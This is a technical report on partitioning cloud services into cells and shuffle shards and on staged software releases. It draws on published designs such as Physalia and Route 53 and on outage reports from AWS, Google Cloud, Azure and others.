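The router is the one component that every customer depends on. If it is down 0.01% of the time, the whole service is out for about 53 minutes a year, however many cells there are. AWS therefore wants the router to do as little as possible. If engineers added a check on whether each customer has paid its bill, a failure in the billing system could stop requests to all 20 cells.

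AWS says that the router cannot be divided the way cells are, but also that engineers should build it as a "cellular component". The two statements are consistent if the operator runs several independent copies of the router, each with the complete map. A crash in one copy then affects only the traffic passing through it, but a wrong map sent to every copy still affects everyone.

In one AWS design, the control plane writes the map to a storage service, and a background process on each router copies any change into memory. That copy lets the router keep working when the control plane or the storage service fails.

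According to AWS, a control plane should stop rather than give out wrong information, while a data plane should keep answering even if its information is out of date. An old map does little harm, because customers don't change cells while the control plane is down. But a router that restarts during the outage loses the copy in its memory, so it needs another copy on its own disk or from a second source. The AWS reference design provides such a source by storing the map in a fixed number of independent database clusters.

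### How large a cell should be

A cell must be large enough for the biggest customer and small enough to test at full load. Larger cells also bring economies of scale, according to AWS. Smaller cells harm fewer customers when they fail, but engineers must run more of them, and 100 cells means 100 copies of the service.

The biggest customer can limit how small the cells get. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests per second and one customer sends 8,000 of them. If every cell must be able to handle that customer and all cells carry equal traffic, the service can have at most 12 cells, and each failure affects about 8% of traffic. If the customer gets a dedicated cell, the operator can divide the other 92,000 requests among 46 cells of 2,000 each, and a failure in one of those affects 2% of traffic.

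AWS is less clear about idle capacity. It says that small cells leave fewer resources idle and that large cells use capacity better, but gives no figures for either claim. Large cells have a statistical advantage. If customers' traffic varies independently, splitting them into 20 groups makes each group's traffic about 4.5 times (√20) as variable relative to its average, so each cell needs proportionally more spare capacity for peaks.

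Once engineers know a cell's limit, they have to enforce it. AWS recommends load shedding, which means rejecting requests that a cell has no capacity to serve. The control plane also needs to track how full each cell is and how much of it each customer uses, so it can place new customers and move existing ones before a cell fills up.

### Moving a customer

Customers grow and operators add cells, so AWS advises building a way to move customers from the first day. An existing service can become "cell zero", with a new router in front of it, and the operator can then move customers out gradually. A move has four steps:

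1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old cell remains the authority on what is correct.
2. Make the copy in the new cell authoritative.
3. Redirect the customer's requests to the new cell.
4. Delete the data from the old cell.

The second step needs the most care. Suppose an account holds $100 and both cells accept changes for a few seconds. The old cell records a withdrawal of $30 and the new cell records one of $50. Their balances are then $70 and $50, when the correct balance is $20. So before the new cell starts accepting changes, the old cell must stop accepting them, and the new cell must receive any changes customers made during the copying.

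If the copying fails, the operator can discard the copy and try again. Going back is harder after the second step, because new changes exist only in the new cell.

Some routers may still have the old map after a move. In the AWS reference design, the old cell keeps a marker that redirects late requests to the new cell. This makes the two cells depend on each other for a while, since the customer's late requests fail if the old cell goes down. AWS also describes a stricter method, in which the control plane completes the transfer before the new cell receives any traffic.

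### Why AWS does not fail over between cells

Poison requests are one danger of moving a failed cell's customers to a healthy cell. Overload and bad releases, the problems AWS built cells mainly to contain, can also follow the customers or recur in the new cell.

If a cell running at 60% of its capacity takes over all the traffic of an equally busy neighbour, it reaches 120% and fails too. Spreading the failed cell's customers over all 19 remaining cells avoids this, because each cell's load rises only to about 63%. However, spreading the customers doesn't stop a poison request. If an automatic system moves the sender to another cell five minutes after each crash, and no cell recovers, all 20 cells will be down in less than two hours.

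Moving customers is much safer when the problem doesn't move with them. Berenberg and Calder (2021), two Google engineers, note in their survey *Deployment Archetypes for Cloud Applications* that operators often drain traffic from an affected part of a system to limit an outage. This works for a power failure, and for a bad release as long as the destination still runs the old version and the release hasn't damaged the customers' data.

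In the first minutes of an outage, operators often don't know what kind of problem they have. They could move customers to a new, empty cell, where a poison request would harm no other customers. This takes time and spare machines, and still requires an intact copy of the data.

The exception is a replica kept in another zone in case a whole zone fails, but it costs much more. Unless the service specifically offers customers resources in one zone, AWS considers it better to spread each cell over several zones, so that the cell survives a zone failure and no customers have to move to another cell.

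### Releasing a change to 20 cells

A faulty release can spread between cells because engineers deploy it to each one. In the personal essay *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, AWS engineer Brooker (2022) calls releases one of the main causes of correlated failure, since they can cross boundaries that often stop requests and broken machines. He writes that releasing a change in stages reduces the number of customers a fault can reach, though not the chance of a fault, and only works if engineers wait long enough between stages to see the fault.

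A service with 20 equal cells might release a new version in waves of 1, 3, 6 and 10 cells, 12 hours apart. The new version reaches 5% of customers in the first wave, 20% after 12 hours, 50% after 24 and 100% after 36. If a defect becomes visible two hours after a cell receives it, engineers can stop the release when it has reached only 5% of customers. If the defect takes 30 hours to show, it has already reached 50%.

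The cells are the same in both cases. The table shows how the result changes with the time between waves, assuming engineers stop as soon as the first cell shows the defect.

| Time until the defect is visible | Waves 4 hours apart | 12 hours apart | 24 hours apart | 48 hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30 hours | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
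| 60 hours | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| *Start of the last wave* | *12 hours* | *36 hours* | *3 days* | *6 days* |

An undivided service can also try a release on a small scale, such as on one of its 20 servers. That server handles 5% of requests, but they can come from any customer. If each request goes to a random server, a customer who sends 50 requests during the trial has a 92% chance of reaching the new version. If the trial runs on one of 20 cells instead, 95% of customers never reach it. Because the cell has its own database, any damage to stored data is also limited to that cell's customers. According to AWS, the two drawbacks of ordinary partial releases are the scope of the damage and the time needed to recover.

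A defect that has reached half the customers may not yet have harmed them. Suppose the 30-hour defect is a slow memory leak. When the first cell fails, three other cells have run the new version for 18 hours and the remaining six for six hours. If engineers restore the old version promptly, nine of the ten cells never fail. But if the defect has been silently corrupting orders from the start, customers in all ten cells have already lost data. Brooker points out that *rollback*, the return to an earlier version, cannot repair data that a faulty version has already corrupted, lost or leaked.

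### How long to wait

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that watches for faults during releases on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and stops the releases it judges responsible. The paper reports that most catastrophic faults appear within an hour of a release, but that Azure detected one fault more than 32 hours after a release. Gandalf therefore checks the hour around each release quickly and then keeps looking for slower faults over 30 days. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* adds that some faults take several days to appear. Microsoft's general guidance, *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, tells engineers to measure the wait in hours and days rather than minutes.

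Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in data-plane releases. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious releases in test and pilot environments, before they reached full production. This supports combining early release stages with close monitoring, though the researchers had no comparable service without Gandalf.

AWS (2021) describes the waits between stages of its releases in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, which include an article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori. A typical release starts on one machine and waits at least an hour. It waits at least 12 hours after reaching the first Region, and two to four hours after each later wave. The whole release takes four or five business days. If an alarm goes off during any wait, the system automatically restores the old version.

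AWS waits longest at the start, when it knows least about the new version. In the 20-cell example, if the three waits are 32, 2 and 2 hours instead of 12 each, the last wave still starts after 36 hours, but the 30-hour defect reaches only 5% of customers. A long first wait can make things worse if the first cell has no customers who trigger the defect. Suppose only customers in the second wave trigger it, and it shows five hours after they receive the new version. Engineers would stop at 20% of customers with equal waits, but with the long first wait, everyone would already have the new version. AWS partly guards against this by choosing a quiet Region for the first wave and a busy one for the second, where customers are likely to use all of the new code.

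Hours are also an imperfect measure of testing because, as Brooker points out, waiting doesn't test the new version if nobody uses it. AWS therefore also requires a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function. Those 100 calls will almost certainly expose a bug that affects one call in ten, but they have only a 1% chance of exposing one that affects one in 10,000. A small first wave makes rare bugs harder to find. In a service with 1,000 requests per second, a bug that affects one request in ten million will appear about every three hours across the whole service, but only about every 56 hours in one cell out of 20.

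Longer waits make releases more likely to overlap. Li and colleagues counted more than 300 releases a day across Azure, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day. Engineers then have to work out which release caused a fault. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder with no immediate effect. A later update to another component failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf identified the later update as the cause.

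### Matching waves to the way a service fails

Which machines go into a wave can matter as much as how many. AWS's *Organizing Software Deployments to Match Failure Conditions* describes how the Route 53 team chose them when the service had just over 50 locations worldwide. Route 53 divides its name servers into four groups, called stripes, and each location generally serves only one stripe. The team put locations from only one stripe in each wave, so a bad release could affect at most one of a domain's four name servers while the other three still ran the old version.

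The first wave was a single location with the team's oldest hardware, where a slowdown would show soonest. Early waves were usually at least 24 hours apart. Later waves combined locations that were far apart, so that users near an affected location would have an unaffected one nearby.

This arrangement works well if the new version stops answering. The computers that look up domains for users typically query at least three of the four name servers at once and use the first reply, so a server that doesn't answer adds only a little delay. The arrangement works less well if the new version gives wrong answers, because a wrong answer can arrive first, and the computers then store it and pass it on to other users.

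The Route 53 team ordered the deployment waves for its control plane by importance. Machines that ran slow monitoring jobs received a change first, and those that handled customers' requests received it last. In AWS's cell designs, engineers can similarly fill the first cell to receive a change with artificial test traffic and other noncritical work.

Urgent changes make all of these waits harder to keep. If engineers release a security fix to the 20 cells in waves half an hour apart, the last wave starts after 90 minutes, so even the defect that takes two hours to appear reaches everyone. AWS allows shorter waits in such cases, but it requires its most senior engineers to examine the change, limits what else is released with it and has people watch the release.

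## What systems in operation show

AWS and a few other operators have described how cell-based architecture and shuffle sharding work in running services. Route 53, for example, releases software in an order that follows the layout of its name servers, which engineers chose mainly to survive attacks and network failures. Some figures in these accounts are measurements, but many are calculations, simulation results or plain claims of success. None of the accounts compares a divided service with an undivided one under the same traffic and faults, so none isolates the effect of partitioning. The closest is a before-and-after comparison from Physalia, a database that supports Amazon's virtual disks.

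### Route 53 and denial-of-service attacks

AWS built Route 53 because customers wanted to use its other services at bare domain names such as amazon.com, as well as at longer names such as www.amazon.com. DNS lets a company redirect the longer name to another provider but not the bare one, so AWS had to host its customers' domains itself.

Services that host domains attract denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a server with traffic until it can't serve anyone else. Requests for domain names are easy to forge, and AWS writes that attackers target domains thousands of times a day. The usual defence at the time was special equipment that filters traffic at high speed, but buying enough to cover every Route 53 domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars and added months to the schedule. AWS instead used shuffle sharding, which let it spend resources only on the domains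 under attack.

AWS calls the results "amazing" and writes that no other customer will notice an attack on one customer's domain. It limits how many servers two domains can share, so an attack on one leaves every other domain at least two servers. AWS claims that two are enough to keep service normal, but it doesn't report how many attacks have occurred or how many other customers noticed them.

### One stripe per location

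Shuffle sharding can't help if a flood of traffic overloads the network connection to a whole location, because every virtual server there depends on that connection. Route 53 deals with this problem by dividing its name servers into four groups, called stripes.

Route 53 lets several locations announce the same internet address, and the internet's routing normally delivers each query to the nearest of them. A resolver is the computer that looks up domain names for users. If AWS had announced all four stripes from every location, a resolver would always reach the nearest location, whichever of a domain's four name servers it chose. But if the path to that location failed, the resolver would lose its connection to all four name servers at once. Experiments at AWS showed that such failures can cause about five minutes of disruption while the internet updates its routes.

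AWS therefore usually announces only one stripe from each location. A domain's four name servers are then in four different places, and a resolver that can't reach one can immediately try another.

This layout adds latency because some name servers are farther away than they need to be. AWS found in experiments that about 80% of resolvers use the fastest name server, so the layout doesn't slow them down in normal operation. If the four stripes answered in 10, 30, 60 and 100 milliseconds, a resolver that picked at random would wait 50 milliseconds on average instead of 10. If the other 20% all picked at random, the average over all resolvers would be 18 milliseconds, compared with 10 if every location announced every stripe. AWS considers the compromise small, though some resolvers end up with the slowest server.

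The same layout lets engineers release software one stripe at a time. AWS also splits each stripe's release into several waves, so the early waves put one name server at risk for only some customers. The top-level domains are not fully independent, because one company, Verisign, runs both .com and .net. If Verisign's systems failed, a domain would keep two of its four name servers.

### The 2011 storage outage

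AWS built Physalia in response to an outage in Elastic Block Store (EBS), its service for virtual disks, called volumes. EBS keeps copies of each volume on different servers and treats one, the primary, as authoritative. When the servers lose contact with each other, something has to decide which copy is the primary, because two primaries could accept conflicting changes. In 2011 the EBS control plane made that decision for every Availability Zone in a Region and also handled customers' requests to create and attach volumes.

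AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes how the failure spread:

1. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 21 April, engineers upgrading the network in one zone sent traffic onto a backup network that was too small for it. Many storage servers lost contact with each other.
2. The engineers reversed the change, and the servers all began looking for space to make new copies. The space ran out, but they kept searching. About 13% of the zone's volumes became "stuck", which means that customers could neither read nor write them.
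3. Requests to create volumes in that zone piled up in the control plane until they had taken all of its capacity to process requests. The control plane then began rejecting requests for the other zones too.
4. Engineers blocked new volumes in the damaged zone, and the other zones recovered within ten minutes. A rare bug then crashed more storage servers. By 5:30 a.m. there were so many primaries to settle that the control plane was overloaded again, and from 8:20 the engineers cut the damaged cluster off from it.

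The boundary between zones contained the failure in the data plane, where less than 0.07% of volumes outside the damaged zone were stuck at the peak. The control plane had no such boundary, and customers in the healthy zones had trouble launching new virtual servers for about 11 hours. AWS restored nearly 98% of the damaged zone's volumes by the middle of the next day but could not restore 0.07% of them in a consistent state.

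The failure affected a larger share of databases than of volumes, because one database uses several volumes and stops if any of them is stuck. At the peak, it affected 45% of the databases that customers kept only in the damaged zone. If each database used four volumes, and 13% of volumes failed independently, the expected share would be 43% (1 − 0.87⁴).

During the recovery, AWS engineers built a separate control plane for the damaged zone. AWS then announced that it would move more of the control plane's work into separate services for each storage cluster.

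### One small database for each volume

*Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes Physalia, a database that AWS began building in 2013 to record which copy of each volume is the primary. Physalia does little work in normal operation, but when a large failure separates many primaries from their copies, thousands of volumes may need it at once, and each is unusable until Physalia responds.

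AWS installs one Physalia system per zone and divides it into a very large number of cells. A cell normally holds the record for a single volume, though Brooker and colleagues mention small sets of volumes in their conference slides. Seven nodes, each on a different server, keep copies of a cell's record. A change takes effect only when at least four of the seven agree, so the cell keeps working with up to three nodes down.

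Physalia's cells share machines, so they are not cells in the strict sense. Each node serves many cells, which makes a cell's seven nodes more like a shuffle shard. The Paper Trail's blog post *Availability in AWS' Physalia* observes that AWS gives up some isolation to pack many cells onto each machine.

Seven copies don't protect a cell from a poisonous update, which passes the initial checks but causes an error, such as a division by zero, when a node tries to apply it. All seven nodes process the same updates in the same order, so all seven can crash. The control plane therefore tries to give every node a different mix of cells. Another cell loses its majority only if it shares at least four nodes with the poisoned one. If the control plane picked each cell's nodes at random from 100, the chance that two given cells would share that many is about one in 3,500.

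The control plane also favours placing a cell close to its users, so placement isn't random, and neighbouring volumes will tend to share more nodes. Brooker and colleagues write that only the poisoned cell "should" be lost, but this is what they expect from the design, and they don't report a count of such events.

### Placement near the customer

When a network splits into two parts that can't communicate, a database cannot both keep its records consistent and answer everyone. Brooker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by noticing that only three machines need any given record: the customer's virtual server and the two storage servers that hold copies of the volume.

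The control plane therefore places each cell near those three machines. In the paper's simplified example, the machines are in different racks of the same row. Physalia puts all seven of the cell's nodes in that row too, since nobody will need the record if the whole row goes down. It spreads the nodes over at least three racks and three power supplies, with no majority on any one supply. With a split of three, two and two, losing any one supply leaves at least four nodes.

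Customers often detach a volume from one virtual server and attach it to another. The control plane moves the cell to follow the volume, replacing one node at a time, and typically finishes within a minute. The paper does not explain how the control plane decides that a cell has failed. The Paper Trail points out that a central monitor could report a cell as healthy when the customer's server cannot connect to it.

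Customers' software also looks up a Physalia cell's nodes in a widely copied directory, so requests don't pass through a cell router. If the directory fails, the software can keep using an old answer. Nodes that have given up a cell keep a forwarding address for it. A wrong directory entry can delay a request but can't corrupt the record. Brooker and colleagues checked this property with TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can search the design for errors.

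All this takes more software than a single database would. Brooker and colleagues concede that one database would be simpler and that, in their experience, simplicity improves availability.

### Why a cell has seven nodes

Larger cells survive small, random failures better, but smaller cells survive better when more than half of all nodes are down. The table shows the calculated share of cells that lose their majority if nodes fail independently. It does not use data from Physalia.

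| Share of nodes down | Cells of 1 node | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | One cell spanning a huge fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

A single database spread over the whole fleet stays fully available until half the nodes fail, and then no volume can use it. If the database were split into cells of seven nodes, 29% of volumes would still have a working record when 60% of nodes were down. Brooker and colleagues say that failures of more than half the nodes are rare but do happen, and that they were a key concern in the design.

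Larger cells also make records less likely to be lost. The paper estimates that a record with seven copies is about 5,000 times less likely to be lost than the volume's data, which has two. Larger cells also have fewer very slow responses, because the other nodes can reach a majority without waiting for one that has paused. Every change requires more messages and storage, but these records are small and rarely change.

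### Releasing software by colour

Gradual releases reveal less about a bad change in a system built to hide failures. Suppose engineers install a new version on randomly chosen nodes, and it crashes every one. When 10% of nodes have the new version, only 0.3% of cells have lost their majority, so customers barely notice. That share rises to 7% of cells at 25% of nodes, and to 29% at 40%.

AWS avoids this by giving every node and every cell a colour. All of a cell's nodes have the same colour, nodes of different colours don't communicate with each other, and engineers release changes one colour at a time. With ten equal colours, a version that crashes nodes would take down the 10% of cells that have the first colour and leave the rest untouched. That is much worse than losing 0.3%, but engineers would be very likely to notice it.

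Colours have a clearer advantage when a faulty version damages data. Deploying that version to a random 10% of nodes would reach at least one node in 52% of cells (1 − 0.9⁷), whereas deploying it to one colour in ten would expose only 10% of cells.

Physalia had a fault of this kind early in its rollout, when a bug in the deployment tools returned a small number of nodes to an old software version. That version had no code to interpret a condition in some updates and ignored it, so those nodes' records diverged from those of the other nodes in their cells. The damage made the cells look empty to the control plane, which deleted them.

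The old software had reached only a few nodes, but cell boundaries did not limit the control plane's error because it could delete any cell. Brooker and colleagues report that they fixed the problem quickly, with little effect on customers. They then limited how fast the control plane may act and gave operators a "big red button" to stop it.

### Simulations and results in production

Before and during the rollout, the Physalia team simulated failures of the routers that connect groups of racks. Even a crude placement method, which swapped nodes between cells when this brought them closer to their users, cut the probability of losing access to a record by up to a factor of four compared with a database at a single point in the network. The team acknowledges that the network model was simplified and outdated. The published results are for cells of five and nine nodes, not seven.

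Another simulation measured how much load a large failure would put on Physalia. A volume needs Physalia when its customer can reach at least one copy but the two copies can't reach each other. As more routers failed, the load rose to a maximum of 29%. It then fell because more volumes were completely cut off from their customers.

A simple calculation gives almost the same maximum. Suppose the customer's server and the two copies are behind three different routers, each working with probability *q*. The volume needs Physalia if the customer's router works and exactly one of the other two does, which has probability 2*q*²(1 − *q*). This probability peaks at 8/27, or about 30%, when a third of the routers are down. Brooker and colleagues report that their simulation closely matched the load they saw in production.

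By 2020, Physalia was running in more than 60 Availability Zones. In one data centre, primaries reached the database on the first try more often after Physalia replaced the older system, and the improvement was very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵). In one large installation, 99% of reads took less than 10 milliseconds, and 99% of writes typically took less than 50.

The before-and-after measurements are good evidence that Physalia was better than what it replaced, but much weaker evidence for partitioning. Physalia also introduced new software and placed records near their users, and the older system had suffered from short overloads, so much of the gain may have come from placement and better handling of load. An average success rate also doesn't measure blast radius.

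### Queues in Kubernetes and Lambda

Kubernetes adopted shuffle sharding after a bug in its Deployment controller made the controller send requests in a tight loop, an incident developers called the "Deployment of Doom." The central server already limited the number of requests in progress, but it distinguished only between reads and changes, so one runaway program could crowd out all the others. The developers wanted to confine the harm to the program that caused it.

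The server now sorts requests into priority levels, which work somewhat like bulkheads. Each level has its own share of capacity but can lend what it isn't using. Within a level, the server takes requests from the queues in a roughly fair rotation. A sender with few requests still faces longer waits or rejections if someone else's requests fill all of its queues.

Kubernetes calculated, rather than measured, the chances of this that its table lists for 1, 4 and 16 heavy senders. The calculation assumes that hands are perfectly random and independent, which Kubernetes describes as close to the truth but not exact.

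Each central server protects only its own processor and memory. The original design did not protect the database behind the servers, and some long-running requests bypass the queues.

AWS Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, reached a similar design in several steps. *Handling billions of invocations*, by Aleksandrov and Pandey, describes how it handles jobs whose senders don't wait for a result. Lambda puts each job in a queue, confirms receipt at once and runs the code later. The simplest arrangement is a single queue for all customers. Placing jobs at random across several queues allows the system to hold more of them, but a very busy customer can fill every queue. Lambda used consistent hashing to confine each customer to one queue, and later gave each customer several queues, placing each new job in the shortest one.

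The article's example has 100 queues. If each customer has two, the chance that two customers have the same pair is 0.02%, and if each has three, the chance that they have the same three is 0.0006%. If each customer had only one queue, a busy customer would delay about 1% of the others. If each has two, about 4% of the others share one queue with the busy customer but can use their other queue.

Aleksandrov and Pandey write that the technique "proved remarkably effective" but do not report delays from before or after the change. They also suggest watching for unusually long queues and moving a customer with sudden peaks to dedicated queues.

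### Shard size as a setting

In Grafana Labs' Mimir database, the operator decides how many machines each customer uses. According to Grafana Labs' *Configure Grafana Mimir shuffle sharding*, the default for most components is zero, which turns shuffle sharding off and lets every customer use all the machines. This balances load well, but an outage then affects everyone. Grafana's log database, Loki, accepts either a number of machines or a fraction of the fleet, according to Grafana Labs' *Isolate tenant workflows using shuffle sharding*. With a fraction of one half, a customer's harmful query could reach half of the machines that run queries.

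Grafana Labs simulated 60 to 70 machines and 1,000 customers to decide how many machines to assign each customer in Cortex, the database it ran in 2021. Each customer received machines in proportion to the number of data series (streams of measurements over time) it stored. With one machine per 20,000 series, the load on machines varied by roughly 20%, and an outage of two machines affected about 2% of customers. With one machine per 40,000 series, the same outage affected fewer than 1% of customers, but the busiest machine held twice as many series as the least busy. In production, Grafana Labs assigned one machine per 20,000 to 30,000 series.

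The 2% is an average, and large customers get much less protection than small ones. Suppose there are 65 machines and a customer loses service if any two of its machines fail. A customer with 100,000 series gets five machines, and a random two-machine outage interrupts its service about 0.5% of the time. A customer with 400,000 series gets 20 machines, and the same outage interrupts its service about 9% of the time.

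Shuffle sharding protects only the components that use it. Cortex first applied an early form of it only to writing data. Cortex's *Shuffle sharding on the read path* acknowledges that a customer with very heavy queries could therefore still affect everyone. When operators reduce a customer's shard in Mimir, older data stays on the machines removed from the shard, so queries that go only to the smaller shard can return incomplete results.

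A more serious weakness appears when a customer repeatedly sends a query that crashes the machine running it. Mimir immediately replaces the crashed machine in the customer's shard with a healthy one, and the next copy of the query crashes that machine too. Grafana Labs warns that all the machines that run queries could go down one by one. The same chain of crashes can happen in an undivided fleet, but here the automatic replacement exposes machines outside the customer's original shard to the harmful query.

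An experimental setting remedies this by delaying the replacement, and Grafana Labs suggests a delay of one minute. If crashed machines restart within that minute, a customer with four machines can crash only those four. If they take longer, the customer will still receive new machines and can crash those too, but the failure will spread more slowly.

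## What incident reports show: failures that crossed the partitions

When Mimir automatically replaces a crashed machine, a harmful query can get out of the customer's shard. Since 2020, much larger faults have escaped from much larger partitions, and AWS, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of them. (Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects other companies' websites.)

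Most of these outages may have crossed partitions because operators divided the servers that do the everyday work but left other layers shared, such as settings, naming, sign-in, routing and the control plane. If so, the shared layers determine the actual blast radius. The 2011 storage outage fits this explanation well, because it spread between zones through a common control plane.

This explanation could easily become true by definition, since a fault that reaches every cell must have got there somehow. It is informative only if it could be wrong, as it would be if wide outages usually came from several partitions failing by coincidence, from overload as traffic moved between partitions, or from many services depending on one failed cell.

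### A shared front end

Kinesis is AWS's service for processing data, such as logs, as it arrives. By 2020 AWS had divided the back end, which does the processing, into many cells. The front end was still a single fleet of many thousands of servers. It checked who was sending each request, limited heavy senders and passed the request to the right cell, so it did the job of a cell router. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes how it failed on 25 November:

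1. Engineers added a fairly small number of servers to the front end, finishing before 4 a.m.
2. Each front-end server ran one thread (a separate strand of work inside a program) for every other server in the fleet. As the servers learned of the new ones, each started more threads, until all of them exceeded a limit set in the operating system.
3. The servers could then no longer finish building their maps of which cell held which data.
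4. Without a working map, they couldn't pass requests to the back-end cells, whatever condition those cells were in.

Errors began at 5:15 a.m., and Kinesis didn't fully recover until 10:23 p.m., about 17 hours later. Engineers took more than four hours to find the cause, partly because the servers were producing so many kinds of error. They then had to restart the whole front end. Building a map uses the same resources as serving requests, so they could bring back only a few hundred servers an hour.

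Dividing the front end would have helped with both problems. In a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 servers, each server would run 4,999 threads, and adding a server would bring all 5,000 closer to the thread limit. If the fleet were split into ten separate front ends of 500, each server would run 499 threads, and adding a server to one front end would not change the thread counts in the other nine. At 400 servers an hour, restarting all 5,000 would take 12.5 hours, while restarting one front end of 500 would take 1.25 hours.

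AWS had begun this work before the outage and afterward promised to "greatly accelerate" it. In the meantime, it moved to fewer, larger servers, which need fewer threads. It also planned a separate front end for a few large AWS services, such as its monitoring service CloudWatch.

The outage also spread to services that used Kinesis. Cognito, which handles sign-in for customers' applications, sends usage data to Kinesis and was supposed to keep working without it. But a hidden bug made its web servers stall once enough unsent data had piled up. CloudWatch lost most of its incoming measurements. Lambda's machines ran short of memory because they were storing measurements they couldn't send to CloudWatch. AWS staff couldn't update the public status page with their usual tool, because it relied on Cognito.

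AWS's network had another such concentration a year later. At the time of the December 2021 outage in Northern Virginia, an internal network hosted monitoring, internal naming, authorization and parts of the control plane for virtual servers (AWS, 2021).

### One name for a whole Region

DynamoDB is an AWS database service in which many other AWS services store their own records. Customers' software finds it by looking up a name specific to each Region, which DNS translates into the addresses of DynamoDB's load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the name for Northern Virginia lost all its addresses late on 19 October 2025.

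A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the load balancers to use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in three Availability Zones, so that losing one zone doesn't stop the updates.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began applying it, but ran into unusual delays.
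2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for the Region's main name with its own old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and by now the result of that check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just applied, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the Region.
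5. The deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

The three Enactors protected the Region against losing an Enactor but not against a wrong update, because all three could write to the same record. If AWS had spread customers over 20 names, with separate plans and separate Enactors, losing one record would have cut off about 5% of customers. AWS chose a single regional plan because it makes capacity much easier to manage.

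DynamoDB was back in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. EC2, the service for virtual servers, keeps a kind of lease on each physical machine, and the leases ran out while DynamoDB was unavailable. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew them all. This took so long that leases timed out before EC2 had finished, which created more work. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart the machines that managed the leases. A backlog of network settings then left new virtual servers without a connection. Health checks on those servers failed, and load balancers that were working properly dropped out of service.

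Two boundaries did much of what AWS designed them to do. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, because only the control plane needed DynamoDB. Customers with copies of their tables in other Regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged.

The boundary between Regions did not fully contain the failure. For about an hour and a half, customers in every Region who used a common type of login could not run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. A defect made Redshift call the sign-in service in Northern Virginia, whichever Region the customer was using.

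AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the bug. It also planned checks against wrong plans, a limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove, and better control of overload in EC2. These repairs make a wrong plan less likely and limit some of the damage, but none of them divides the regional plan.

### Policy data that skipped the waves

Google's Service Control program checks requests to Google Cloud against customers' quotas and other policies. Each Region has its own copy of the program and its own store of policy data. In May 2025 Google added new quota checks and released the code one Region at a time. Part of the new code had a bug, but that part ran only when a particular kind of policy was present. No Region had such a policy during the release, so the code reached every Region without anyone testing the faulty part.

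On 12 June someone entered a policy that contained blank fields. According to Google's account, reprinted by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the system copied the policy to every Region within seconds. In every Region, Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, and crashed again for the same reason.

In effect, Google sent a poison request to every partition at once. The regional copies were separate, but they ran the same code and received the same data, and Google had released only the code in stages. As Brooker explains, waiting doesn't test code that nobody uses, so the two weeks between the release and the crash did not expose the bug.

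Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the new checks everywhere within 40. Recovery took longer in some large Regions. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database holding the policies, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status page.

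Google promised to send globally copied data out gradually, with time to notice problems, even when the business wants it everywhere at once. It also said new code in critical programs would start switched off, so engineers could turn it on Region by Region. And it plans to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that a broken check lets requests through. That seems sensible for quotas, where the worst result is temporary overuse, but it would be much riskier for permission checks.

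Google had a narrower outage that followed the same pattern in February 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traces nearly two hours of errors to a changed setting in a safety filter that all of its Gemini AI models used. Customers who switched from one Gemini model to another would still have depended on that filter.

### A staged release that finished too soon

Microsoft's Azure Front Door receives traffic for customers' websites at more than 210 locations around the world and passes it on. If a server, a location or a region fails, traffic moves elsewhere. But every location holds every customer's settings, so one customer's settings can harm all the other customers.

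Front Door sent new settings out in waves, and a protection system checked the health of the servers before each wave. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two outages in October 2025 that this system failed to prevent, for different reasons.

The protection system had blocked some faulty data, but on 9 October engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. The data then crashed servers at the next stage of the rollout, mainly in Europe, where availability fell by about 6%, and in Africa, where it fell by about 16%.

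On 29 October, another piece of faulty data loaded normally and every health check passed, without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The servers crashed only later, when a background task tried to free memory that the old settings had used. By then the data had reached every site, and connections failed for all applications that used Front Door. InfoQ (2025) reports a disruption of nearly nine hours that also slowed Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

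The two outages are useful to compare because they happened on the same platform in the same month. The first fault crashed servers as they loaded the data, and it affected only part of the network even though engineers had overridden the safeguard. The second fault passed every safeguard and affected everyone, because it didn't cause a crash until after the rollout had ended.

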